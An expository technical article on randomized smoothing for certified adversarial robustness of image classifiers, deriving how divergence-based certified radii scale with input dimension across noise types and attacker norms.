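# How certified robustness bounds built by summing per-coordinate divergences depend on input dimension

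## How added noise gives a robustness guarantee

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input below a stated size can alter the label a classifier gives it. Randomized smoothing provides this guarantee for neural networks that are too large to analyse directly. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a small share of the labels.

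Some proofs quantify "slightly" with a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They calculate the divergence that the change causes in each colour value of the image and add the results. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many colour values as one of 32 by 32, so the sum can be much larger, and a guarantee that holds at low resolution can fail at high resolution.

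### Measuring a change to an image

An image classifier's input is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, represent a colour image of h by w pixels as a vector of 3hw numbers between 0 and 1, the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. Each number is a coordinate, and the input dimension, d, is the number of coordinates. Three datasets are common in this field. MNIST has grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually crop them to 224 by 224, so d = 150,528.

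An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that the classifier gives it a different label. The change can be too small to see. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Any guarantee needs a limit on what the attacker may do, usually on the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original. Carlini and Wagner describe three common measures of size (ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), and *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also lists ℓ1. For example, brightening a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (about 0.031) in all three colour channels alters 300 coordinates.

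| Measure | What it counts | Size of the brightened patch |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | coordinates that change | 300 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 9.4 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes (Euclidean length) | 0.54 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one coordinate | 0.031 |

(Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels for ℓ0, which would make the first entry 100.) None of the four matches human perception. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats a limit of this kind as a threat model, a statement of the attacker's powers, and values it for making those powers explicit and reproducible.

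The choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ matters most when the dimension changes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε may change every coordinate by ε at once. The ℓ2 length of that change is the square root of d terms, each equal to ε²:

‖δ‖₂ = √(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = √(dε²) = ε√d.

At ε = 8/255, the ℓ2 length ε√d is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for an ImageNet image. The ImageNet perturbation is seven times as long, although the largest change to any colour value is the same in both. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) notes this accumulation over coordinates and proposes dividing the ℓ2 distance by the number of dimensions. This overcorrects when every coordinate changes by ε, because dividing ε√d by d gives ε/√d, whereas dividing by √d would recover ε.

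Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one coordinate, 80 in each of ten, or 8 in each of a thousand. Spread evenly over all 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet picture, the same budget allows a change of about two thirds of a grey level in each.

### The smoothed classifier

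A failed attack proves little, because a better search might have succeeded. Zhao contrasts this with a certificate, which proves that no perturbation within a given set changes the prediction. The certified radius is a perturbation size below which this proof holds, whether or not the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that an image an attacker has already altered can also be certified.

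Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function from images to labels. In its standard form it adds independent Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(x + η) = c] is largest.

The probability of that winning label is the top-class probability, p_A. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. At σ = 0.25, a common setting, the noise typically changes each colour value by about 64 grey levels out of 255.

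The guarantee holds for every base classifier, but it is useful only if f still classifies noisy images correctly. A network trained only on clean images often does not. The usual remedy is to train f on images with the same noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that this requires more computation and can lower accuracy on clean images. More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the image. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier's accuracy without any attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was both correct and certified against ℓ2 changes below 0.5 on 49% of the test images.

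Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first runs f on 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate label. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many, k, receive that label. The raw share k/n could be too high by luck. The procedure replaces it with a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most 0.001. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound,

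Beta⁻¹(0.001; k, n − k + 1),

the 0.001 quantile of a Beta distribution. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies receive the candidate label, the bound is about 0.89. If all 100,000 of 100,000 do, it is 0.99993, and no finite sample brings it to 1. When the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

Practice has changed little since. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 100 copies for the first stage and 10,000 for the second, with the same failure probability, and Lin and colleagues give 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image as typical. The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly conservative; *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a randomized version whose error rate exactly equals the nominal rate. The bound does not depend on the input dimension d, so the same counts give the same estimate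 for a handwritten digit and a large photograph. If the guarantee weakens as d grows, the cause must be a lower p_A or the next stage of the proof, which converts p_A into a radius.

### Telling two noisy images apart

That conversion depends on how easily an observer could tell a noisy copy of the original image from a noisy copy of the perturbed one. Let P and Q be two distributions with densities p and q. Robustness proofs mostly use three divergences to measure how much P and Q differ.

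Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

Rényi divergence is a family with an adjustable order α, and a higher order gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q:

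R_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx.

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that it never decreases as α rises and that it becomes the KL divergence at α = 1. (They define total variation without the factor ½, so their values are twice those used here.) Neither KL nor Rényi divergence is symmetric in general, although for two Gaussians of equal spread the order of P and Q makes no difference.

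Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to a single coordinate gives a bell curve of possible values centred on the original value. If an attacker shifts the coordinate by 8/255, the curve's centre moves by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

| Divergence | Formula for a shift δ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1 | 0.050 |
| KL | δ²/2σ² | 0.0079 |
| Rényi, order 2 | αδ²/2σ², with α = 2 | 0.0157 |

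Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The first formula follows because the best test between two Gaussians of equal spread is a threshold, a result that Cohen and colleagues use in their proof. In this case the threshold is halfway between the centres. A total variation of 0.050 means that an observer who sees one noisy value, and knows that the original and the shifted version are equally likely, can guess which it was with at most 52.5% accuracy. Pinsker's inequality links the first two rows, since total variation never exceeds √(KL/2), which is 0.063 here.

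### From the noise to the label

The classifier computes its label from the noisy image alone, so it can discard information but cannot add any. The data-processing inequality states this formally: for any function f, the divergence between the two label distributions is at most the divergence between the two distributions of noisy images. For total variation, this holds because f outputs "cat" exactly when the noisy image falls in the region that f labels "cat", and total variation is already the largest difference in probability over all regions. The inequality also holds for KL and Rényi divergences, and for others listed in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019).

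Because of the inequality, the proof only needs to analyze the noise, and the result then applies to any neural network. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes this point explicitly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, use the inequality to build a certificate in three steps.

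1. Bound the divergence between the noisy images. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most L, the Rényi divergence is at most αL²/2σ².
2. Apply the data-processing inequality. The two label distributions are then no further apart than αL²/2σ².
3. Compare this with the divergence budget, the smallest divergence between label distributions at which the winner could change. If the bound is below the budget, the label stays the same.

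Only the third step uses the votes. Suppose sampling shows that the winning label has a probability of at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for any rival. For the rival to draw level, the probabilities must move at least as far as 0.5 and 0.5. The KL divergence of that tie from the original split is

½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51,

and this is the budget. In total variation the budget is 0.4, the distance from 0.9 to 0.5. Setting L²/2σ² equal to 0.51 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.01σ. Li and colleagues derive the budget for every order α above 1 and keep the order that gives the largest radius, which raises the figure to 1.03σ.

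A different proof, which finds the worst possible base classifier directly, gives 1.28σ from the same votes and is exact for Gaussian noise. It performs best among the methods that Cullen and colleagues compare. Divergences are still used because the exact calculation is often impractical. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which deals with attackers who tamper with training data, explains that the exact test is workable only for simple kinds of noise and attack, and that each new combination needs a new derivation by hand. A divergence bound needs only the divergence of the noise, which can be calculated one coordinate at a time when the noise is independent in each coordinate.

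Dimension enters the proof here because the noise is independent across coordinates, so their KL divergences add. In the example above, shifting one coordinate by 8/255 gives a KL divergence of 0.0079, about 1.5% of the budget of 0.51. Shifting 64 coordinates by that amount stays within the budget, and shifting 65 exceeds it. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can shift all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, or all 150,528 of an ImageNet image. The total divergence from shifting every coordinate by 8/255 is therefore 49 times as large for the ImageNet image, but the budget doesn't grow with dimension because it depends only on the votes.

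## Adding up the divergence of each coordinate

The KL calculation for shifted colour values is one case of a five-step method that applies whenever the noise is independent across coordinates.

1. For each coordinate i, calculate the divergence D_i(δ_i) between its noisy values before and after a shift of δ_i.
2. Add the d values.
3. Find the largest total that any perturbation within the attacker's limit can produce.
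4. Calculate the divergence budget from the label probabilities.
5. Certify the label if the largest total is below the budget.

Step 2 needs a divergence that adds across coordinates, and not every divergence does.

### Which divergences add

Let P be the distribution of noisy copies of the original image and Q that of the perturbed image. Because the noise is independent, the density of P is a product of one-coordinate densities,

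p(x) = p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d),

and q(x) factorizes in the same way. The logarithm turns the ratio of the two products into a sum:

ln(p(x)/q(x)) = ln(p₁(x₁)/q₁(x₁)) + … + ln(p_d(x_d)/q_d(x_d)).

KL divergence is the average of the left side over draws from P. Each term on the right depends on a single coordinate, so its average is the KL divergence of that coordinate. Therefore

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P₁‖Q₁) + … + KL(P_d‖Q_d).

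For Rényi divergence, the integral itself factorizes:

∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx = ∫ p₁^α q₁^(1−α) dx₁ · … · ∫ p_d^α q_d^(1−α) dx_d.

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives a sum of one-coordinate Rényi divergences. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this additivity for every order from 0 to infinity. For Gaussian noise, the terms αδ_i²/2σ² add up to α‖δ‖²/2σ², where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

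Both results are equalities, so step 2 does not loosen the bound, however many coordinates there are. If a certificate based on KL or Rényi divergence is weaker than it could be, the looseness comes from another step.

Other measures of difference combine across coordinates by different rules. The last column of the table gives the result of each rule for 64 coordinates that all shift by 8/255 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25.

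| Quantity | Rule for independent coordinates | Result for 64 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | values add | 0.504 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | values add | 0.504α |
| Hellinger affinity, ∫√(pq) | values multiply | 0.882 |
| 1 + χ², where χ² = ∫(p − q)²/q | values multiply | 2.74 |
| Total variation | at most the sum | at most 3.20 (true value 0.384) |
| Pure differential-privacy bound, a cap on the absolute value of ln(p/q) | bounds add | no finite bound |

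The Hellinger affinity, ∫√(pq), measures the overlap between p and q and equals 1 when they are identical. It multiplies across coordinates because √(pq) is a product over coordinates. The same is true of 1 + χ², which equals ∫p²/q. The Rényi divergence of order 1/2 is −2 ln(affinity), and the divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). The divergence of order infinity is the largest value of ln(p/q), which is infinite for Gaussian noise because p/q grows without limit in the tails.

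Total variation needs a separate proof. Replacing the coordinates of P with those of Q one at a time turns P into Q in d steps. Step i changes only coordinate i, so the total variation distance between the distributions before and after it is exactly TV(P_i, Q_i). By the triangle inequality, TV(P, Q) is at most the sum of these distances.

That bound can be very loose. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a bound of 3.20 is uninformative. With votes of 0.9 and 0.1, the budget is 0.4, and adding total variations certifies a shift of only 7 coordinates, compared with 64 for KL divergence. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) regard total variation as the most natural measure for classification but choose Rényi divergence, because it is easier to compute and a small Rényi divergence implies a small total variation.

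The method needs a divergence that adds across independent coordinates and obeys the data-processing inequality. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) prove in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* that every such divergence that meets a mild finiteness condition is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences (formally, an integral over orders).

### The budget for a Rényi divergence

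For step 4, Li and colleagues derive a formula for the budget at every order α above 1. Let p be the label distribution for the original image, with p_A the probability of the winner and p_B that of the runner-up. Define an average of the two,

M = ((p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)).

This is the harmonic mean at α = 2 and approaches the geometric mean as α falls to 1. The budget is

B_α = −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M).

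The lemma states that if a label distribution q has a different winner from p, then R_α(q‖p) is at least B_α.

The proof finds the distribution q that is closest to p among all those in which the original winner no longer leads. Since α is above 1, minimizing R_α(q‖p) means minimizing

s = Σ q_i^α p_i^(1−α),

where the sum runs over the labels. Suppose label i was more likely than label j under p but is less likely under q. Exchanging q_i and q_j would lower s by

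(p_i^(1−α) − p_j^(1−α)) (q_i^α − q_j^α),

which is positive because both factors are negative. The closest q therefore never reverses the original order. The winner must lose its lead without falling behind, so it ties with the runner-up at some shared probability q₀.

Calculus then settles the remaining values. Minimizing s, subject to the probabilities adding to 1, gives q_i = c·p_i for every label outside the tie and q₀ = c·M for the two labels in it. The probabilities add to 1 only if

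c = 1/(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M).

Substituting these values gives s = c^(α−1), so the smallest divergence is ln c, which is B_α. (The published appendix has a minus sign before 2M in the denominator of c, but its final formula is correct.)

Setting the Gaussian divergence αL²/2σ² equal to B_α gives the ℓ2 radius,

L = σ√(2B_α/α).

Suppose again that p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. As α approaches 1, M approaches √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and the formula gives the KL budget again, −ln 0.6 = 0.511. Other values of α give different radii from the same votes.

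| Order α | Budget B_α | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Hellinger) | 0.223 | 0.945σ |
| 1 (KL) | 0.511 | 1.011σ |
| 1.47 | 0.783 | 1.032σ |
| 2 (χ²) | 1.022 | 1.011σ |
| 4 | 1.379 | 0.830σ |

A higher order raises the budget, but it also raises the divergence of the noise in proportion to α. The budget cannot exceed −ln(1 − p_A + p_B), which is 1.61 in this example, so the radius shrinks towards zero at very high orders. The best order is about 1.47, which gives a radius only 2% larger than KL does.

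The runner-up's probability matters more than the order. In the example, a single rival label receives all the remaining votes. If two rivals received 0.05 each, the KL budget would rise to 0.746 and the radius to 1.22σ. Practitioners often forgo this gain. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) follows Cohen and colleagues in setting p_B to 1 − p_A, because nearly all the remaining votes usually go to one label.

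Hayes also derives budgets for KL, Hellinger, χ² and total variation, but wrongly ranks KL below both Hellinger and χ². The ranking uses ‖δ‖²/σ² as the KL divergence between two Gaussians of variance σ², which is twice the correct value. That expression would be correct for a variance of σ²/2, the convention the same paper uses for a wider family of noise. With the correct value and two labels, KL gives the same radius as χ² and a radius at least as large as Hellinger's.

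Exchanging the two distributions in R_α(q‖p) leaves the Gaussian divergence unchanged but changes the budget. In the example, the KL divergence of the tie from the original split is 0.511, while that of the original split from the tie is 0.368, which would give a radius of 0.86σ. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* prints the lemma with p and q exchanged, which makes the lemma false, although the radius the paper takes from it is correct.

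Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the larger of the two KL radii is valid. They also apply the budget to systems that discard some of the noisy copies and count votes only among the rest, a case the exact Gaussian certificate does not cover. In one example with σ = 1, the label changes at a distance of 0.1. Applying the exact Gaussian formula to the surviving votes gives a radius of 0.119, which is too large. A KL certificate gives 0.095, even with the less favourable order of the distributions.

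### The earlier PixelDP certificate

Li and colleagues set out to improve on PixelDP. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method. Differential privacy keeps published results from revealing any one record in a database by adding enough noise that changing a record barely alters the probability of any result. PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

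The formal condition has two parameters. Privacy research calls them ε and δ, but because those letters already stand for the ℓ∞ limit and the perturbation, they are κ and τ below. For every set S of outcomes, the noise must satisfy

P(S) ≤ e^κ Q(S) + τ,

and the same inequality with P and Q exchanged. Pure differential privacy is the case τ = 0, which is equivalent to a cap of κ on the absolute value of ln(p/q). A positive τ allows exceptions, which Gaussian noise needs because of its tails.

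The condition limits how far each label's probability can move. The winner's probability cannot fall below (p_A − τ)/e^κ, and the runner-up's cannot rise above e^κ p_B + τ. The label is safe if the winner's lower limit exceeds the runner-up's upper limit, which rearranges to

p_A > e^(2κ) p_B + (1 + e^κ)τ.

For Gaussian noise, Lecuyer and colleagues take a standard formula from the privacy literature. It guarantees the condition for all perturbations of ℓ2 length up to

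L = σκ/√(2 ln(1.25/τ)), with κ at most 1.

The user can choose κ and τ to maximize L. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the safety condition allows τ up to (0.9 − 0.1e^(2κ))/(1 + e^κ). L is largest at κ ≈ 0.94 and τ ≈ 0.069, which gives a radius of 0.39σ. Rényi divergence with the best order gives 1.03σ for the same probabilities, more than 2.5 times as large.

Part of this loss comes from the safety condition, which assumes the worst fall in the winner's probability and, separately, the worst rise in the runner-up's. With only two labels, the winner keeps its lead as long as the runner-up's probability stays below one half. Using the simpler condition 0.1e^κ + τ < 0.5 raises the radius to 0.54σ, at κ = 1.

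Most of the remaining loss comes from the standard Gaussian formula. For a shift of r standard deviations, the smallest τ that satisfies the privacy condition is

Φ(r/2 − κ/r) − e^κ Φ(−r/2 − κ/r).

At r = 0.39 and κ = 0.94 this is about 0.0016, one fortieth of the 0.069 that the formula requires.

A Rényi bound also carries more information than a PixelDP bound. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* proves that if the Rényi divergence of order α is at most αρ for every α > 1, then for any τ the noise satisfies the PixelDP condition with κ = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/τ)). The converse holds only when τ = 0.

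In simulations over many pairs of probabilities, Li and colleagues found that their radius was always larger than PixelDP's, even with the best κ and τ for each pair. When p_A was far above p_B, their radius was more than twice as large. Their certificates were also stronger on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though part of that advantage came from a training method that makes the network more stable under noise.

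PixelDP nevertheless showed that networks of practical size could be certified. Lecuyer and colleagues certified about 60% of test images on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.1. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that a practical defence against ℓ∞ perturbations would need tighter bounds.

### Adding before or after taking the worst case

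Steps 2 and 3 must come in that order. The correct procedure adds the divergences of the actual shifts and then looks for the worst perturbation:

max over permitted δ of [D₁(δ₁) + … + D_d(δ_d)].

A shortcut finds the worst shift for a single coordinate and multiplies its divergence by d:

d × max over permitted shifts t of D(t).

Maximizing each coordinate's divergence separately and adding the results gives a valid upper bound on the total divergence, because a sum cannot exceed the total of its terms' separate maxima. The bound equals the true maximum only if a single permitted perturbation produces the worst shift in every coordinate.

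Under an ℓ2 limit of L, no such perturbation exists. With Gaussian noise, the actual KL divergences add up to

δ₁²/2σ² + … + δ_d²/2σ² = ‖δ‖²/2σ²,

which is at most L²/2σ² and does not depend on d. The attacker may spend the whole limit on one coordinate or spread it over all of them, and the total is the same. The shortcut starts from the fact that any one coordinate can shift by L, which costs L²/2σ². Multiplying by d gives dL²/2σ², which is d times too much. It is the divergence of a perturbation that shifts every coordinate by L. That perturbation has length L√d, far outside the attacker's limit.

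The divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so overstating the divergence by a factor of d shrinks the radius by a factor of √d. With votes of 0.9 and 0.1 and σ = 0.25, adding the actual KL divergences gives a radius of 0.253 for an image of any size. The shortcut gives 0.0046 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.00065 for an ImageNet image. The decline with resolution comes entirely from the shortcut. The correct sum gives a smaller radius than the exact certificate, by the same proportion whatever the input dimension.

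Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the shortcut is correct because the attacker can shift every coordinate by ε at once. Both procedures give dε²/(2σ²). The factor d is part of the true KL divergence between the noisy images, so reordering the steps cannot remove it.

Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|z|/λ), shows how the correct order works when the total depends on how the attacker spreads the perturbation. A shift of t in one coordinate produces a Rényi divergence of

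h(t) = 1/(α − 1) · ln[α/(2α − 1) · exp((α − 1)t/λ) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) · exp(−αt/λ)].

Li and colleagues apply this formula to whole images, replacing t with the ℓ1 norm ‖δ‖₁. The formula is then exact only when a single coordinate changes. When several change, the exact divergence is the sum of the h(|δ_i|), and h(‖δ‖₁) is an upper bound on it.

The reason is that h is convex and h(0) = 0. Its graph therefore lies below the straight line from the origin to any later point on the curve. If T is the sum of all the shifts t_i, then h(t_i) is at most (t_i/T)·h(T). Adding these inequalities over the coordinates gives

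h(t₁) + … + h(t_d) ≤ h(T).

The difference can be large in the KL case, where h(t) = t/λ + exp(−t/λ) − 1. A shift of λ in one coordinate has a divergence of 0.368. Spreading the same total shift evenly over 100 coordinates reduces the divergence to 0.005, but the formula with the ℓ1 norm still gives 0.368.

This looseness does not affect the certificate, because an attacker with an ℓ1 limit of L can put the entire perturbation into one coordinate, where the formula is exact. The worst total over all permitted perturbations is therefore h(L), whereas the shortcut would give d·h(L).

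As α grows without limit, h(t) approaches t/λ and the budget approaches −ln(1 − p_A + p_B), so the ℓ1 radius approaches −λ ln(1 − p_A + p_B). This is 1.61λ when p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. PixelDP, with τ = 0, gives (λ/2) ln(p_A/p_B), or 1.10λ for the same probabilities. Li and colleagues note that their ℓ1 radius is the best possible when there are two labels.

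## How fast the sum grows with dimension

Under Gaussian noise, the largest KL sum does not depend on the input dimension d for an ℓ2 attacker and is proportional to d for an ℓ∞ attacker. Both results are special cases of one formula, which depends on the attacker's norm and on how fast a single coordinate's divergence grows with the size of its shift.

### The growth law

Suppose that shifting one coordinate by t adds c·|t|^q to the sum, where the constants c and q depend on the noise and the divergence. For Gaussian noise and KL divergence, c is 1/(2σ²) and q is 2. The attacker may choose any perturbation whose ℓp norm,

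‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

is at most r. (Here p and q are numbers, not densities.)

An attacker who puts the whole perturbation into one coordinate produces a sum of c·r^q. One who spreads it evenly shifts each coordinate by r/d^(1/p), since d shifts of that size have an ℓp norm of r, and produces

d · c · (r/d^(1/p))^q = c·r^q·d^(1−q/p).

Spreading gives the larger sum when p exceeds q, and concentrating is at least as good otherwise. No other perturbation does better. If p exceeds q, the power-mean inequality limits the average of |δ_i|^q to (r^p/d)^(q/p), the value that even spreading reaches. If p is at most q, every ratio |δ_i|/r is at most 1, so raising it to the power q instead of p cannot increase it, and the sum of (|δ_i|/r)^q is at most 1. Therefore

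largest sum = c·r^q·d^(1−q/p) if p > q, and c·r^q if p ≤ q.

Setting this equal to the divergence budget B gives the certified radius:

r = (B/c)^(1/q) · d^−(1/q − 1/p) if p > q, and (B/c)^(1/q) if p ≤ q.

The table shows what happens to the radius when an image grows from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, which multiplies d by 49.

| Attacker's norm | Radius if q = 2 | Change from 32×32 to 224×224 | Radius if q = 1 | Change from 32×32 to 224×224 |
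|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | does not depend on d | none | does not depend on d | none |
| ℓ2 | does not depend on d | none | shrinks as d^(−1/2) | divided by 7 |
| ℓ4 | shrinks as d^(−1/4) | divided by 2.6 | shrinks as d^(−3/4) | divided by 18.5 |
| ℓ∞ | shrinks as d^(−1/2) | divided by 7 | shrinks as d^(−1) | divided by 49 |

The budget B and the constant c scale the radius but do not affect how fast it shrinks as dimension grows. Clearer votes or a better Rényi order therefore enlarge the radius by the same factor at every resolution.

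For q = 2 the exponent has a simple geometric meaning. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, note that the farthest point of an ℓp ball of radius r, for p above 2, lies at an ℓ2 distance of r·d^(1/2−1/p). Certifying the ball with Gaussian noise means certifying that ℓ2 length. The same conversion applies to the exact Gaussian certificate. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020), the resulting radius for p of at least 2 is

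r = σ/(2d^(1/2−1/p)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The exact certificate improves the constant and leaves the exponent as it was. (Later proofs show that a better exponent is out of reach for a wide class of smoothing methods.)

Experimental results are consistent with the prediction for ℓ1. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) trained networks with uniform noise and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, certified accuracy was 49% on ImageNet and 59% on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 4, it was 25% on ImageNet and 18% on CIFAR-10. The two datasets differ in many ways besides dimension, but if the certified radius shrank with d, certified accuracy would have been far lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

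For noise with density proportional to exp(−‖x‖_∞/λ), the ℓ1 radius is 2dλ(p_A − ½), which grows with the dimension d when λ is fixed. But keeping the standard deviation of each coordinate at σ requires λ to shrink as √3σ/d, which cancels the d and leaves a radius of about 2√3σ(p_A − ½), the same as for uniform noise.

### Where the exponent comes from

A divergence is never negative and is zero when the shift t is zero, so t = 0 is a minimum. If the divergence is a smooth function of t, its slope there is zero and its leading term for small shifts is quadratic, which is why smooth noise gives q = 2.

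The coefficient comes from the Fisher information of the noise, which measures how strongly a shift changes its density. For noise with density u it is

I = ∫ u′(z)²/u(z) dz,

and for small t

R_α ≈ (α/2)·I·t², with KL as the case α = 1.

van Erven and Harremoës state this limit for every finite positive order, provided the family of distributions is "sufficiently regular", without saying exactly what that requires. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) supplies explicit conditions and a proof for orders above 1. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) assumes three derivatives of the log-density and finds that the squared Hellinger distance, ∫(√p − √q)², equals I·t²/4 up to a cubic remainder. KL divergence is I·t²/2 to the same accuracy, so near zero the choice of divergence changes only c.

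For Gaussian noise, I = 1/σ², and the quadratic formula is exact for shifts of any size. The result does not require three derivatives, since the Laplace density has a corner at its centre and its KL divergence still begins with a quadratic term, t²/2λ². For shifts much larger than λ, the divergence grows almost linearly, but the budget confines an ℓ∞ attacker on a large image to small shifts, so q = 2 applies there.

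Smooth noises can also be ranked by their Fisher information, which is at least 1/σ² for any noise with standard deviation σ, by the Cramér–Rao inequality. Only Gaussian noise reaches this minimum. Laplace noise has twice the Fisher information at the same σ, so its KL radius for small shifts is smaller by a factor of √2.

The quadratic law does not require independent coordinates. For systems that discard some noisy copies, Khilji and colleagues prove that the divergence for a small shift is the Gaussian value multiplied by v/σ², where v is the variance of the surviving noise in the direction of the shift. If v/σ² is at most Λ for every direction and centre, the divergence radius falls by at most a factor of √Λ, and its dependence on d stays the same.

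The argument fails for uniform noise because the density jumps at the ends of its range. If the noise in a coordinate is uniform between −b and b, a shift of t moves a fraction t/(2b) of the probability outside the old range. The total variation is therefore t/(2b), so q = 1. KL divergence is infinite because some noisy values are possible before the shift and impossible after it. The Rényi divergence of order 1/2 is finite, but it equals −2 ln(1 − t/(2b)), which is also approximately linear for small t.

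The exponent can also lie between 1 and 2. For example, a semicircular density falls to zero at each edge as the square root of the distance to that edge. Its order-1/2 divergence grows as t^(3/2), so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as d^(−2/3).

For small shifts, the exponent cannot exceed 2. The Hellinger distance H(t), the square root of the squared distance above, obeys the triangle inequality, so dividing a shift of t into n equal steps gives H(t) ≤ n·H(t/n). H(t/n)² is therefore at least H(t)²/n², which means the squared distance cannot fall faster than quadratically as the shift shrinks. Van Erven and Harremoës show that KL divergence and every Rényi divergence of order 1/2 or more are at least as large as the squared Hellinger distance. Smooth noise is therefore the best case for adding these divergences, and even then the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d.

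The exponent can also come from the divergence instead of the noise. The following table gives ℓ∞ radii in grey levels (multiples of 1/255) for votes of 0.9 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate. The "exact" columns give the largest radius that the same noise and votes can support. They use the Gaussian formula above, a high-dimensional approximation by Yang and colleagues for Laplace noise, and a formula for uniform noise from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019).

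| Noise | Divergence added | q | CIFAR-10, sum | CIFAR-10, exact | ImageNet, sum | ImageNet, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | KL | 2 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 0.166 | 0.211 |
| Laplace | KL | 2 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 0.118 | 0.149 |
| Gaussian | total variation | 1 | 0.021 | 1.47 | 0.00042 | 0.211 |
| Laplace | Rényi, order infinity | 1 | 0.024 | 1.04 | 0.00048 | 0.149 |
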